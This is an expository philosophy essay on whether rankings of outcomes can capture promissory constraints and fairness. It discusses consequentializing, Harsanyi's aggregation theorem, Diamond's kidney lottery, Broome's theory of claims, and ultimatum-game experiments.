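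A third approach forbids only options whose risk is above some limit, such as 5%. Suppose Ann has made two promises for Saturday, and her plan for keeping each has a 4% chance of failing. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one plan fails is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%. Each plan is permissible on its own, but the two together are forbidden if they count as a single plan for the day.

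People who believe in absolute bans face these problems even without a ranking, because they must still say how much risk of a forbidden act is acceptable. Brown avoids the issue by considering only which act would in fact have the best outcome. The problem is less serious for promises than for killing, because most people agree with Ross that a promise can be overridden if keeping it would do enough harm. A large finite weight can represent that view and gives sensible results in the train and bicycle cases.

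### Verdicts that no ranking can match

Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be consequentialized. Dreier's version, quoted in S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), is that "each plausible moral view has a consequentialist extensional equivalent", meaning a consequentialist theory that agrees with it about every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a weaker version, in which the verdicts need only be "nearly the same". Portmore's and Dreier's claims depend heavily on what "plausible" means. According to Baumann, consequentializers mostly use the word to exclude theories with certain structural features, such as allowing moral dilemmas, but if they exclude too many theories, their claim becomes uninteresting.

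Brown shows exactly which verdicts can be matched. He assumes that each act leads to one possible world and that any person might have to choose from any finite set of worlds. A theory's verdicts then fit a single complete ranking, the same for everyone, if and only if they meet three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality.* Given the same set of options, the same ones are right whoever is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas.* At least one option is right in every choice.
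- *Dominance.* If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is not right in any choice that includes x.

The proof ranks x at least as high as y if x is right when x and y are the only options. Because there are no dilemmas, any two options can be compared this way. Dominance ensures that the comparisons never form a cycle and still hold when there are more options. Agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

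Ann's verdicts violate agent neutrality. If the choice is between a world in which only Ann breaks a promise and one in which only Carl does, Ann should choose the second and Carl the first. Brown considers allowing for this by ranking pairs of a world and a person, but objects that the ranking is not unique. No one ever has to choose between "this world, as Ann" and "that world, as Carl", so one can change how those two pairs compare without changing any verdict.

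The lack of uniqueness matters to Brown because he defines "the good" as the one thing that everyone ought to maximize. He compares the term to "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought was released in burning. Their theory was false because there was no such substance, and consequentialism is likewise false if no single thing ought to be maximized. This is a reasonable objection to calling Ann's theory a form of consequentialism, but any of the equivalent rankings would match her verdicts. Without agent neutrality, Brown's proof still works for one person at a time, and shows that the person's verdicts at a given moment fit some ranking exactly when they meet the other two conditions.

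Dilemmas are a more serious obstacle. If it is always wrong to break a promise and Ann has made two that conflict, she does wrong whatever she does. But any complete ranking of a finite number of options puts at least one at the top. One could try to make room for dilemmas by allowing some outcomes to be incomparable, so that no option is at least as good as all the others. Brown replies with the example of a guide who has promised to show a visitor one of Britain's very most impressive sights and takes him to Salisbury Cathedral. Stonehenge is neither more impressive than the cathedral, nor less, nor equally impressive. The visitor has no complaint, because nothing in Britain is more impressive than the cathedral. Brown concludes that an option is among the best if nothing is better, and that a consequentialist cannot call such an option wrong.

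Brown finds dilemmas implausible and counts ruling them out as a point in consequentialism's favour. Conflicting promises seem like dilemmas largely because Ann still has a debt to the promisee she lets down, but one can recognize that debt without saying that every option is wrong. A ranking can identify the right act in that case, but the remaining debt is not a position in the ranking.

Many people also think that we are sometimes free to do less than the best. Brown gives the example of a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, the minimum is 96, so the 80-unit option is wrong. If the 120-unit option is replaced with a 60-unit one, the minimum falls to 80 and the 80-unit option becomes right. The 100-unit option is available and right in both cases, so the theory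 violates dominance. Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism, which lets people sacrifice their own interests for smaller benefits to others, also violates it. It counts an option as right if it maximizes either everyone's well-being or the well-being of everyone except the agent. For example, the possible results for the agent and one other person might be (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). When all three are available, the first two are right and the third is wrong. When only the last two are available, both are right, because each has a total of 1.

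A consequentializer can match these theories by letting the value of an outcome depend on the alternatives as well. Brown objects that this again leaves no single thing for everyone to maximize. It also makes the claim that verdicts can be matched almost trivial. If every choice can have its own ranking, one can always score the right options 1 and the wrong ones 0. This works for any theory without dilemmas, but the scores can't help anyone decide what to do in a new case, because assigning them requires already knowing which options are right.

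### What Ann ought to favour

Emet accepts that a ranking that varies with the agent can have the required form, but he objects that its numbers could not measure how good or bad outcomes are. He assumes that the worse an outcome is, the more disfavour it deserves. So if Ann's breach is worse relative to her than both strangers' breaches together, it must deserve more of her disfavour than theirs do. Emet finds it self-centred for Ann to treat a wrong as much more regrettable because *she* committed it.

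He supports this with a comparison to good deeds. Suppose that either you or Jane could help John, a stranger to both of you, and Jane would help him slightly more. If you insisted on helping him yourself, you would seem to be seeking glory. Emet asks why your own wrongs should deserve special disfavour when your own good deeds deserve no special favour. In his view, the reason not to wrong someone comes from their claim on how you act, which doesn't extend to which outcomes you favour. On this account, Ann can hope that the strangers somehow get the taxi even though she is required to take it herself, because Ben has a claim on what she does.

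The comparison with good deeds is less convincing for promises than for killing. Emet himself says that contractual and parental obligations may be exceptions, and a promise is much like a contract in this respect. Ann would not be vain to want to help Ben herself when a neighbour could carry the boxes slightly faster, because she was the one who promised. Her promise gives her some reason to favour the outcome in which she keeps it, but it does not show that she should disfavour her own breach ten times as much as anyone else's. Emet can fairly ask what justifies the rest of the weight.

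Portmore instead ranks outcomes by how much reason the agent has to prefer them, without claiming that higher-ranked outcomes are better. Emet grants that this may accommodate constraints formally, but doubts that people have reason to prefer other people's wrongs to their own. If he is right, Ann's ranking is still accurate about what she should do but misleading about what she should want.

### One ranking in the first person

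Howard tries to match constraints without letting an outcome's goodness vary from person to person. He starts from a form of consequentialism that judges acts by the results the agent expects. Suppose Lois Lane can make one phone call before aliens destroy the world. She doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. Howard gives "Superman arrives" a value of 10 and "Clark arrives" a value of 1, and assumes she is 99% sure of getting the person she calls. Calling Superman has an expected value of 9.91 and calling Clark has one of 1.09, even though the same man would come. Howard concludes that two outcomes can differ in value when they differ only in how they appear to the person choosing.

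Howard then applies this to thoughts about oneself, which philosophers call *de se*. In his example, you are about to give up a prize to a woman in the next queue who seems to need it more, when you realize you have been looking at yourself in a mirror. "She gets the prize" and "I get the prize" describe the same event, but until then you had treated them as different outcomes. He adds the common assumption that first-person thoughts are private, so only Ann can think of her breach as "I break my promise", while Carl thinks of it as "Ann breaks her promise".

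Everyone can now use the same ranking, which places "two other people break their promises" above "I break my promise". The lower outcome is Ann's own breach when Ann is choosing and Carl's own breach when Carl is choosing. The four-step argument no longer leads to a contradiction, because its first two steps no longer describe Ann's breach as the same outcome. The first step, which required Ann's breach to be worse than Carl's and Dina's together, now describes it from Ann's point of view as "I break my promise". The second step, which compared Ann's breach with "Ann and Dina break theirs", describes it as "Ann breaks hers", which has a different place in the ranking.

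Howard also has an answer to Brown, whose condition of agent neutrality compares what different people should do when they have the same options. If some of Ann's options are outcomes that only she can have, Carl never has the same options, so the condition doesn't apply. Brown concedes that limiting which choices people can face might be another way to consequentialize a theory.

The theory implies that a breach is worse when the agent thinks of it as her own than when someone else thinks of the same event. This implication seems to violate the principle that things cannot differ in value without differing in some other respect. Howard replies that the outcomes do differ because they are representations, which can differ in value even when they represent the same thing, as two paintings of the same landscape can differ in beauty. He also argues that anyone who believes in constraints must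 give special importance to the first person. A rule that Ann must not break promises would not guide Ann if she had forgotten that she was Ann, so she needs the rule that *she herself* must not break them.

This argument makes constraints and Howard's theory seem odd in the same way, so it helps only those who already accept constraints. Howard admits another limitation, which is that a policymaker who adds up values for everyone sees Ann's breach in the third person, so its special disvalue disappears from the total. He also notes that varying the outcomes from person to person is logically equivalent to varying how people evaluate them. His version therefore matches no more verdicts than a ranking relative to Ann, but it keeps the ordinary meaning of "best" while requiring Ann to take the taxi. He leaves aside time, which he expects to treat in the same way, using thoughts about what is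 happening now.

### How far the verdicts can match

For promises like Ann's, a ranking can match the verdicts if it ranks histories and if either the ranking or the outcomes vary with the agent and the time. At least one option must also be right in every choice, and adding or removing alternatives must not change how two options compare. Most people's convictions probably come close to meeting these conditions, which guarantee that some ranking exists. But a ranking as simple as "10 for mine and 1 for theirs" may not work once promises differ in seriousness and promisees can release the promiser.

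Philosophers still dispute whether the method works for whole moral theories. Paul Hurley argues that it fails even for standard theories such as Kant's and Aristotle's, because either the ranking omits something that affects the verdicts or the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. Baumann thinks it is not yet clear whether consequentializers can overcome all the technical difficulties.

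A theory of duties can also be made to match the verdicts of a consequentialist theory. Baumann describes a proposal by Benjamin Sachs to write every consequentialist verdict as a commandment that doesn't mention outcomes. The list would be absurdly long, but using Ross's prima facie duties and adjusting their weights from case to case would give something closer to a recognizable theory. If a utilitarian says that Ann should give up the taxi, a follower of Ross can say that her duty to help the strangers outweighs her promise this time. They would agree about what Ann should do, but only the utilitarian would have decided by ranking outcomes.

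## Can a ranking of outcomes register unfair treatment?

A broken promise is an event, so a ranking of histories can count it. Unfair treatment is harder to represent. If two patients need a hospital's only kidney, whether the patient who goes without has a complaint depends on how strong her claim was, how the hospital chose, and how it treated the other patient. Two hospitals could leave their patients in the same condition even though only one acted fairly. Fairness also raises the question of how a single ranking should combine several people's interests. The economist John Harsanyi gave the most influential answer, and the best-known objection to it concerns the fairness of tossing a coin.

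### Why add up utilities?

Harsanyi stated his theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Mongin and Pivato (2018) recount in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* that he built it from the decision theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern had recently developed. It has three premises. The first is that the ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so each person has a utility function over gambles. The second is that the moral ranking of gambles satisfies the same conditions. Under the third, the *Pareto principle*, two gambles rank equally in the moral ranking if they are equally good for everyone, and one ranks higher if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It follows that the moral ranking orders gambles by a weighted sum of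 individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum without advanced mathematics. Suppose two people, Carl and Dina, each have a utility of 0 for the worst result they could have and 1 for the best. Let M(c, d) be the moral utility of the outcome in which Carl's utility is c and Dina's is d, with M(0, 0) = 0 and M(1, 1) = 1.

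1. Compare two coin tosses. The first leads to (c, d) or to (0, 0), and the second leads to (c, 0) or to (0, d). In both, Carl has an even chance of c and Dina has an even chance of d, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good.
2. The moral ranking follows expected utility, so ½M(c, d) + ½M(0, 0) = ½M(c, 0) + ½M(0, d). Since M(0, 0) is 0, M(c, d) = M(c, 0) + M(0, d).
3. For Carl, having c for certain is as good as having his best result with probability c and his worst otherwise, because that is how his scale was set up. If Dina stays at 0 throughout, the Pareto principle makes these equally good morally. So M(c, 0) = c × M(1, 0), and similarly M(0, d) = d × M(0, 1).
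4. If we write w for M(1, 0) and v for M(0, 1), then M(c, d) = wc + vd.

Harsanyi's original version used only the part of the Pareto principle about equally good gambles, which allows negative weights. The stronger version makes the weights positive. If it also makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being, everyone's utility can go on one scale with equal weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to combining several objectives in machine learning, a problem that also arises when developers pool people's preferences to train a system.

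Amartya Sen objected that a sum of utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and another with 0 have about 3.2. The equal distribution ranks higher although total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that Harsanyi's theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism, since it is compatible with giving priority to people who are worse off. An objective of Harsanyi's kind can therefore give considerable weight to how well-being is distributed.

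It is less clear that such a ranking can give weight to equality as such. The first step of the derivation treats a coin toss that gives both people their best result or both their worst as no better than a toss that gives one of them the best and the other the worst. Someone who dislikes unequal results might prefer the first toss, since it never leaves one person worse off than the other. For this reason, several philosophers and economists accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the principle still lead to something close to a weighted sum, so relaxing it slightly would not achieve much.

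### One kidney and two patients

Peter Diamond's objection, published in 1967, concerns the second premise. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, illustrates it with a single kidney. Suppose two patients, Carl and Dina, have equal claims to the kidney, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. Giving it to either patient produces a total utility of 1. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of ½, which also totals 1. The three policies are therefore equally good on Harsanyi's ranking. Bradley and Stefánsson describe the contrary judgment that, whoever gets the kidney, it is better if the other patient had a fair chance of getting it.

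Changing the numbers cannot make the toss better than both of the other options, because its value is always the average of theirs. If Carl's utility had twice the weight of Dina's, giving him the kidney would be worth 2, giving it to her 1, and the toss 1.5. Giving priority to the worse off makes no difference either, because one patient ends up with the kidney and the other without it under every policy. The objection also doesn't depend on adding up utilities. Any ranking of the two end results that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixing prospects, usually called *independence*, must treat a toss between equally good results as no better than either.

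Diamond accepted the independence axiom for a person choosing for herself. He thought an individual could reasonably care only about final states, but that society also has an interest in how the choice is made. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in their private affairs, so society could not be exempt from a condition that binds individuals. If a hospital has one kidney for two patients and neither result is better than the other, it is hard to see how tossing a coin to choose between them could improve matters.

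A defender of Harsanyi can still recommend lotteries because they prevent favouritism, reassure patients that nobody could have bribed the doctor, and spare the doctor a painful choice. These benefits are all effects on people's lives, so a sum of utilities can include them. But suppose the doctor is alone with two unconscious patients who have no relatives, and nobody will ever learn how she chose. If she gives Carl the kidney because she likes his face, Dina still seems to have a complaint. The case parallels Ross's deathbed promise, and a utilitarian who denies that Dina has a complaint disagrees with most people who try to treat others fairly.

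### Valuing the chances

One reply to Diamond is to give up independence and let the ranking depend on each person's chances directly. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed functions of this kind in 1992. A simple example multiplies the patients' expected utilities instead of adding them. Giving Carl the kidney is then worth 1 × 0 = 0 and giving it to Dina 0 × 1 = 0, so the toss ranks highest at ½ × ½ = ¼.

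Preferring a coin toss to either outcome causes a problem once the coin has landed. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat to give to her daughter or her son. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. She tosses, and the daughter wins. The son points out that his mother can now either give the treat to his sister or toss again, and that she has said she prefers tossing. If her preferences haven't changed, she should toss again after every toss, and neither child will ever get the treat.

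Multiplying the utilities also wrongly favours tossing the coin again. Once Carl has won the toss, giving him the kidney is worth 0 and another toss is worth ¼. The mother in Machina's example can sensibly refuse another toss because her son has had his chance. Machina argued that her attitude to handing over the treat may properly depend on the risks the children have already run. A planner who evaluates options only by future chances cannot give the mother's answer.

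Multiplying expected utilities also fails to register whether results are equal, which many people care about. It does register unequal chances, but a toss that helps both patients or neither is worth ½ × ½, the same as a toss that helps one at the other's expense.

### Putting the unfairness into the outcome

The mother's answer suggests a way to keep independence. For her, "my daughter has the treat after a fair toss" and "my daughter has the treat because I picked her" are different outcomes, and the first is better. The philosopher John Broome defends this treatment of Diamond's case in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Suppose that being passed over without a chance lowers a patient's utility by 0.2. If the doctor simply chooses Carl or simply chooses Dina, the sum of utilities is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If she tosses a coin, the sum is 1 whoever wins, so the toss is now best under Harsanyi's addition.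 After the toss, giving the winner the kidney involves no penalty, so there is no reason to toss again.

The penalty lowers the utility of the person the doctor passes over. Broome regards unfairness as bad for the person who suffers it, even if she feels nothing and never finds out. If unfairness were bad without being bad for anyone, two policies could be equally good for everyone while one was worse overall, contrary to the Pareto principle. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain affect how well someone's life goes, cannot accept this view. Anyone who accepts Broome's view must deny that end states contain everything relevant to a person's utility, because Dina's utility depends on whether a toss took place.

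This redescription resembles adding Ann's breach to the history. But the mother's treat is not a constraint on her own conduct, and the ranking can be the same for every agent. Each skipped lottery lowers the sum by 0.2, so if a nurse can ensure that two doctors each hold a fair lottery by skipping one herself, skipping it gives the higher sum. Whether she may treat Dina unfairly to save two other patients from unfair treatment is the taxi problem again, and anyone who thinks she may not will need a ranking relative to the nurse as well.

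### Claims in proportion to their strength

Justifying the figure of 0.2 requires a theory of fairness. Broome published one in 1990, and *Treating Broome Fairly* later defended it, arguing that critics had misunderstood what the theory implies. In this theory, a person has a *claim* to a good when there is a duty to her to provide it. There can also be reasons to give her the good that are not claims. Broome imagines that somebody must go on a mission that will probably kill her. The candidates are alike except that one has talents that make the mission more likely to succeed but do not make her more likely to survive. Her talents are a reason to send her, but they do not weaken her claim to stay alive. Sending her may be the best thing to do, but it is still unfair to her.

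On this account, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If Carl's claim to a medicine is twice as strong as Dina's and there are 300 millilitres, he should get 200 and she should get 100. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, their claims should be satisfied equally. The requirement is purely comparative, so a doctor who threw the kidney away would treat them perfectly fairly, though she would do something terrible in another respect. Giving the kidney to one patient satisfies that patient's claim entirely and the other's not at all. A lottery at least gives each of them a chance, which Broome considers a partial substitute for the kidney itself.

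Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, applies the theory to a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing. If each life is worth 1, the toss has an expected value of ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3, while saving the five is worth 5 minus the badness of the unfairness to the sixth person. Saving the five is better as long as that badness is below 2. The ranking is useful here because it includes fairness as one good among others, and the arithmetic shows how much of it one would give up.

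A claim in Broome's sense is very close to what Ben has against Ann, except that the strength of Ben's complaint doesn't depend on what Ann did for anyone else, whereas Dina's does depend on how the doctor treated Carl. If there had been no kidney for anybody, she would have had bad luck but no complaint of unfairness. An objective that counts unfairness must therefore contain information about several people at once: what each could claim, what each received, and what chance each had. (It may also need to know who went first last time, as when children take turns, and that kind of dependence on order causes trouble for reward functions.)

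### How finely may outcomes be divided?

If the mother may distinguish between two ways of giving her daughter the treat, anyone accused of inconsistency can use the same defence. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because turning down the climb would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice replies that "staying at home" is two outcomes, one in which he has turned down Rome and one in which he has turned down the Alps. That makes four outcomes in all, he says, and his preferences among them don't form a cycle.

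The reply works for any set of preferences. If any difference between two situations makes them different outcomes, nobody compares the same outcomes twice, and neither independence nor the ban on cycles rules out any preferences. Harsanyi's second premise would then be trivially satisfied, and his theorem would imply nothing about which policies are better.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Holding a fair toss makes such a difference, since it is reasonable to care whether somebody had a chance. But using a ten-pence coin instead of a twenty-pence coin does not, so a doctor who preferred the kidney to go to Carl after tossing one coin but to Dina after tossing the other would be inconsistent. Maurice's preferences are consistent if cowardice is a good reason to think worse of staying at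 home, and cyclical otherwise.

This keeps the axioms from being empty, but it means that we cannot check whether someone's preferences are consistent without first deciding which preferences are reasonable. Broome accepts that consequence and uses it against the view, associated with Hume, that reason requires only that our preferences fit together. The consequence is awkward for anyone who hoped that a ranking would explain fairness, because we need to know that depriving Dina of a chance wrongs her before we may enter it as a separate outcome. The ranking therefore records a judgment about fairness that we had already made.

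Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that Harsanyi's proof assumes that any result for one person can be combined with any result for another, an assumption he left unstated for decades. They think it is harmless, because an ethical theory may be applied to any logically possible situation. But if results are redescribed to include how they came about, some combinations are not logically possible. For example, Carl cannot lose a fair toss for a kidney that Dina receives without any toss. Redescription doesn't refute Harsanyi, because the theorem can be proved without the assumption, but the mathematics is then harder and the weights are no longer unique.

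### The same offer with different alternatives

Broome's test depends on judgments about which differences matter. Laboratory games provide evidence about which differences people respond to. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both receive their proposed shares, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Responders often refuse offers below a quarter of the total.

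Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained such refusals in 1999 by a dislike of unequal payoffs. In a game with two players, where the responder gets x and the proposer gets y, her utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The number α measures how much she dislikes having less than the proposer, and β how much she dislikes having more. They assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. If the proposer keeps 8 and offers her 2, accepting gives her a utility of 2 − 6α and refusing gives her 0, so she refuses if α is more than one third.

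Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether only payoffs matter. In their "mini-ultimatum" games, the proposer could choose only between two fixed divisions. One was always 8 for himself and 2 for the responder (8/2). The other was 5/5 in one game, 2/8 in another, 10/0 in a third and 8/2 again in a fourth, which left him no real choice. A responder with Fehr and Schmidt's utility function should treat the 8/2 offer the same way in every game, because the utility of accepting it, 2 − 6α, does not depend on what else the proposer could have offered. But rejection rates varied systematically with the alternative.

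*Fairness overrides reputation* (Güney and Newell, 2013) repeated the experiment with 50 psychology students, all of them responders. Each student decided in advance, for all four games, whether to accept each possible offer. The students believed that the offers came from other students, but a computer generated them at the rates at which Falk's proposers had made them. Refusing the 8/2 offer cost a student one Australian dollar. In a second experiment, with 45 participants, the proposer did not choose between the two divisions, so an unequal offer was no longer evidence of his intentions. The table gives the percentage who rejected 8/2.

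| Alternative to 8/2 | Proposer in control | Proposer not in control |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60% | 37% |
| 2/8 | 42% | 33% |
| 10/0 | 18% | 15% |
| None | 14% | 22% |

The same students who refused two units when the proposer could have shared equally mostly accepted them when his only alternative was to keep everything. Rejection rates differ between studies. For the game with the 10/0 alternative, Güney and Newell cite 9% from Falk's experiment and almost 28% from a later one by Matthias Sutter. The difference between having a fair alternative and having none is more stable. *The other side of the coin*, a study of the hormone oxytocin, reports rejection rates of about 55% with a fair alternative and 22% without one.

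Fehr and Schmidt's model is partly right, since some responders refuse 8/2 even when nobody could have offered anything else, but it cannot explain the rest of the first column. More surprisingly, the second column shows that taking away the proposer's control only reduced the gap between the 5/5 and 10/0 games from 42 percentage points to 22. Güney and Newell conclude that responders react both to intentions and to how the outcome compares with the other possible one, and that intentions count for more. They also considered whether students were refusing offers out of a habit of protecting their reputations. In a third experiment, with 96 participants, reputation and future dealings were really at stake, yet rejections averaged 52% when the alternative was 5/5, no higher than before. Rejections rose mainly in the game without an alternative, where they averaged 49%.

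Economists have tried to write these reactions into a utility function, and *Reciprocity models revisited* (Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer, 2024) compares two attempts. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger measure the unkindness of an offer by how far it falls short of the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs the proposer could have given the responder. When the alternative to 8/2 is 5/5, the midpoint is 3.5 and the shortfall is 1.5. When the alternative is 2/8, the midpoint is 5 and the shortfall is 3, so responders should be angrier. Güney and Newell's students rejected the offer less often in that game, presumably because they did not expect the proposer to accept 2 for himself. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher instead multiply the inequality of the offer by a factor for intention, which is highest when the proposer could have offered more without ending up with less than the responder.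 That makes 8/2 worst when the alternative is 5/5, as the students thought, but it treats the 2/8 and 10/0 alternatives alike, although the students distinguished between them.

Hinz and colleagues tested both models on almost 500 people in twelve games. Distance from the midpoint predicted rejections poorly. The intention factor predicted them well when proposers had two options but badly when they had four. These failures show that a ranking can take account of alternatives without becoming trivial, because formulas that specify in advance how the alternatives matter can turn out to be false, as they have so far.

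### Money, alternatives and words

*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews many such experiments and lists seven regularities in how people play one-shot games for money. Preferences that depend only on everyone's payoffs can explain three of them: people give money to strangers, refuse low offers, and cooperate when it would pay them not to. Among these preferences, wanting larger payoffs for everyone can fit people's choices better than disliking inequality. In a set of experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, the first was consistent with 97% of the choices and the second with 75%.

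The other four regularities concern lying, additional options, ways of avoiding the game, and wording. To test the effect of additional options, John List gave each person in one group $10 and their partner $5, and let the person give the partner up to $5 more. About 70% gave something, most commonly $2.50. People in another group could also take a dollar from their partner. Only 20% took it, but the most common choice was now to give nothing. Some people apparently prefer giving $2.50 to giving nothing when they can only give, but prefer giving nothing when they can also take. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber found that people consider giving nothing much less inappropriate when taking is possible. Other experimenters found that some people would pay a dollar to avoid having to decide.

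People also disagree about who has a claim to what. In an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, participants produced money, in amounts that depended partly on effort and partly on talent, and then divided it. Judging by their divisions, about 40% thought everyone should get the same, 43% thought effort should count but talent should not, and 17% thought people should keep what they had produced. A ranking of final payoffs could represent only the first view, because the other two depend on how the money was produced.

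Capraro and colleagues conclude that "outcome-based" preferences, by which they mean preferences over monetary payoffs, cannot describe how people behave. This conclusion does not rule out rankings of histories, because a history can also include who produced the money, what the proposer could have offered, and whether anyone lied. Their evidence about wording is harder for such rankings to accommodate. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues found that responders refuse an offer more often when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another game, labelling an equal division "more fair" made people more likely to choose it. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that many recipients, when allowed to choose the instructions the other player will read, pick the ones likely to earn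 them more.

A ranking meant to predict behaviour would have to treat "refusing, under the first label" and "refusing, under the second" as different outcomes. By Broome's test this is usually a mistake, since the act, the payoffs and the alternatives are the same, and the wording gives the proposer no better claim to his 8 units. There are exceptions. People cooperate at different rates when experimenters call the same game the "community game" or the "Wall Street game", and they may infer from the name what the other player expects, which a fair person has reason to consider. An objective fitted to people's choices would include the effects of labels whether or not they give a fair person such a reason, and the two kinds of effect can't be separated using the choices alone.

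## If the ranking gives the right verdicts, does it give the right reasons?

Suppose someone has fully worked out Ann's ranking of histories, and it matches her verdicts in every case. Her own breach counts as a loss of 10 and anyone else's as a loss of 1, with whatever adjustments the harder cases need. The history in which she takes the taxi to Ben ranks highest. Philosophers who accept all this still disagree about whether she should take the taxi *because* that history ranks highest.

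### Where the 10 came from

Someone following the recipe in *Consequentializing moral theories* gives Ann's breach a weight of 10 because she ought to keep her promise even if two strangers break theirs. If Ben asks Ann why she ought to keep it, she can't explain by citing the weight, because the weight was chosen to match the verdict that she ought to. S. Andrew Schroeder concludes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that rewriting a theory in this way doesn't seriously threaten a committed non-consequentialist. A follower of Ross can accept the ranking as a summary of her verdicts and keep her own explanation of them.

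In *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, Schuessler (2020) compares a ranking that gives the right verdicts to Ptolemy's astronomy. Until the seventeenth century, Ptolemy's system gave the same observable positions for the stars as the sun-centred system, but did not explain them as well. James Dreier had proposed that "nothing but extension matters in a moral view", where a view's extension is the set of acts it counts as right. Schuessler reports that Dreier then revised this proposal to require that a consequentialized theory also contain counterparts of the original theory's justifications.

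It is hard to say what those counterparts would be. Mark Schroeder argues that "good relative to Ann" cannot mean good *for* Ann, and cannot mean good in Ann's opinion either, because her promise binds her whatever she thinks. Dreier answers that the phrase is a theoretical term like "electron", which gets its meaning from its role in a theory. But physicists believe in electrons because the theory predicts results that nobody used in constructing it. A weight chosen to fit the taxi case needs similar independent support.

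Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, separates two ideas that make consequentialism attractive: that it is always permissible to do what is best, and that the goodness of states of affairs helps to explain why acts are right. A ranking built from verdicts satisfies the first idea but doesn't support the second. Some consequentialists, including Dreier, are content with that, while others regard the result as a non-consequentialist theory in consequentialist form. Daniel Muñoz argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (2021) that even the first idea loses its appeal. In his view, it seemed compelling because of a view of action in which killing and letting die are equivalent if their results are the same, and anyone who ranks one killing as worse than several deaths has given up that view.

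Consequentializers can reply that the verdicts aren't the only support for the weights. Portmore argues that if Ann rightly breaks a minor promise to save a life, she should still regret it, which suggests that she ought to want to keep her promises, and not only that she usually ought to keep them. People also ought to save a life when they can do so without sacrificing anything and no ban forbids it. To explain that, even a believer in bans must accept that people should have certain ends, or aims, and should pursue them. Portmore thinks these two claims are enough to explain the verdicts without any bans. To adapt his examples, Ann may break a promise to help a friend move house if that will save someone's limb, prevent a million comparable breaches by others, or prevent five later breaches of her own. A theory of absolute bans needs an elaborate rule with an exception for each case, while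 a theory of ends only needs to weigh ends against each other.

He adds a case in which there may be no fact about whether someone made a promise. Lupe, who had been drinking, said at a party that she would vote for a certain candidate. It may be indeterminate whether she was sober enough to promise, or whether she was promising or predicting. If so, it is also indeterminate whether a ban on breaking promises requires her to vote for that candidate. If she ought instead to want it to be true that she has broken no promise, she can weigh that aim against the good another candidate would do.

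These are good arguments against absolute bans, but Ross's prima facie duties aren't absolute, and overriding one also leaves something to regret. In a later version of *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore takes no position on theories like Ross's and allows readers to substitute "reasons" for "ends" throughout. If the substitution doesn't affect the argument, regret supports Ross's theory just as well as it supports a ranking.

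### Two ways of bringing something about

A consequentializer might say that every reason for action concerns outcomes anyway, so a good explanation of Ann's duty has to go through a ranking of them. Hurley, in *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle*, thinks that this confidence comes from a set of views that support one another:

- Value belongs to states of affairs, or at least matters to action only through a ranking of them.
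- Every reason to act is a reason to promote some state of affairs.
- Every action aims at bringing about some state of affairs.
- Every desire is a desire that some state of affairs obtain.

Each view has trouble with ordinary examples, and its defenders usually respond by appealing to the other views. If someone doubts that all reasons are reasons to promote something, defenders reply that all actions aim at states of affairs. If someone doubts that, defenders reply that actions come from desires, and that desires are for states of affairs. Hurley observes that standard rational choice theory builds in the views about reasons, actions and desires. Anyone who begins with expected utility has therefore accepted most of these views before asking about promises.

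He responds by distinguishing two senses of "bringing about". In the first, every completed action brings something about, whatever the agent's reason. When Ann keeps her promise, she brings it about that she keeps it. Someone who donates to famine relief also brings something about in a stronger sense, because her reason for donating is a state of affairs, namely that fewer people starve. Many actions don't seem to be like that. A cook breaks eggs because she is making an omelette, which is another action rather than a state of affairs. Ann goes to Ben out of respect for him. She may also think it good when people keep their promises, but that isn't her main reason for going.

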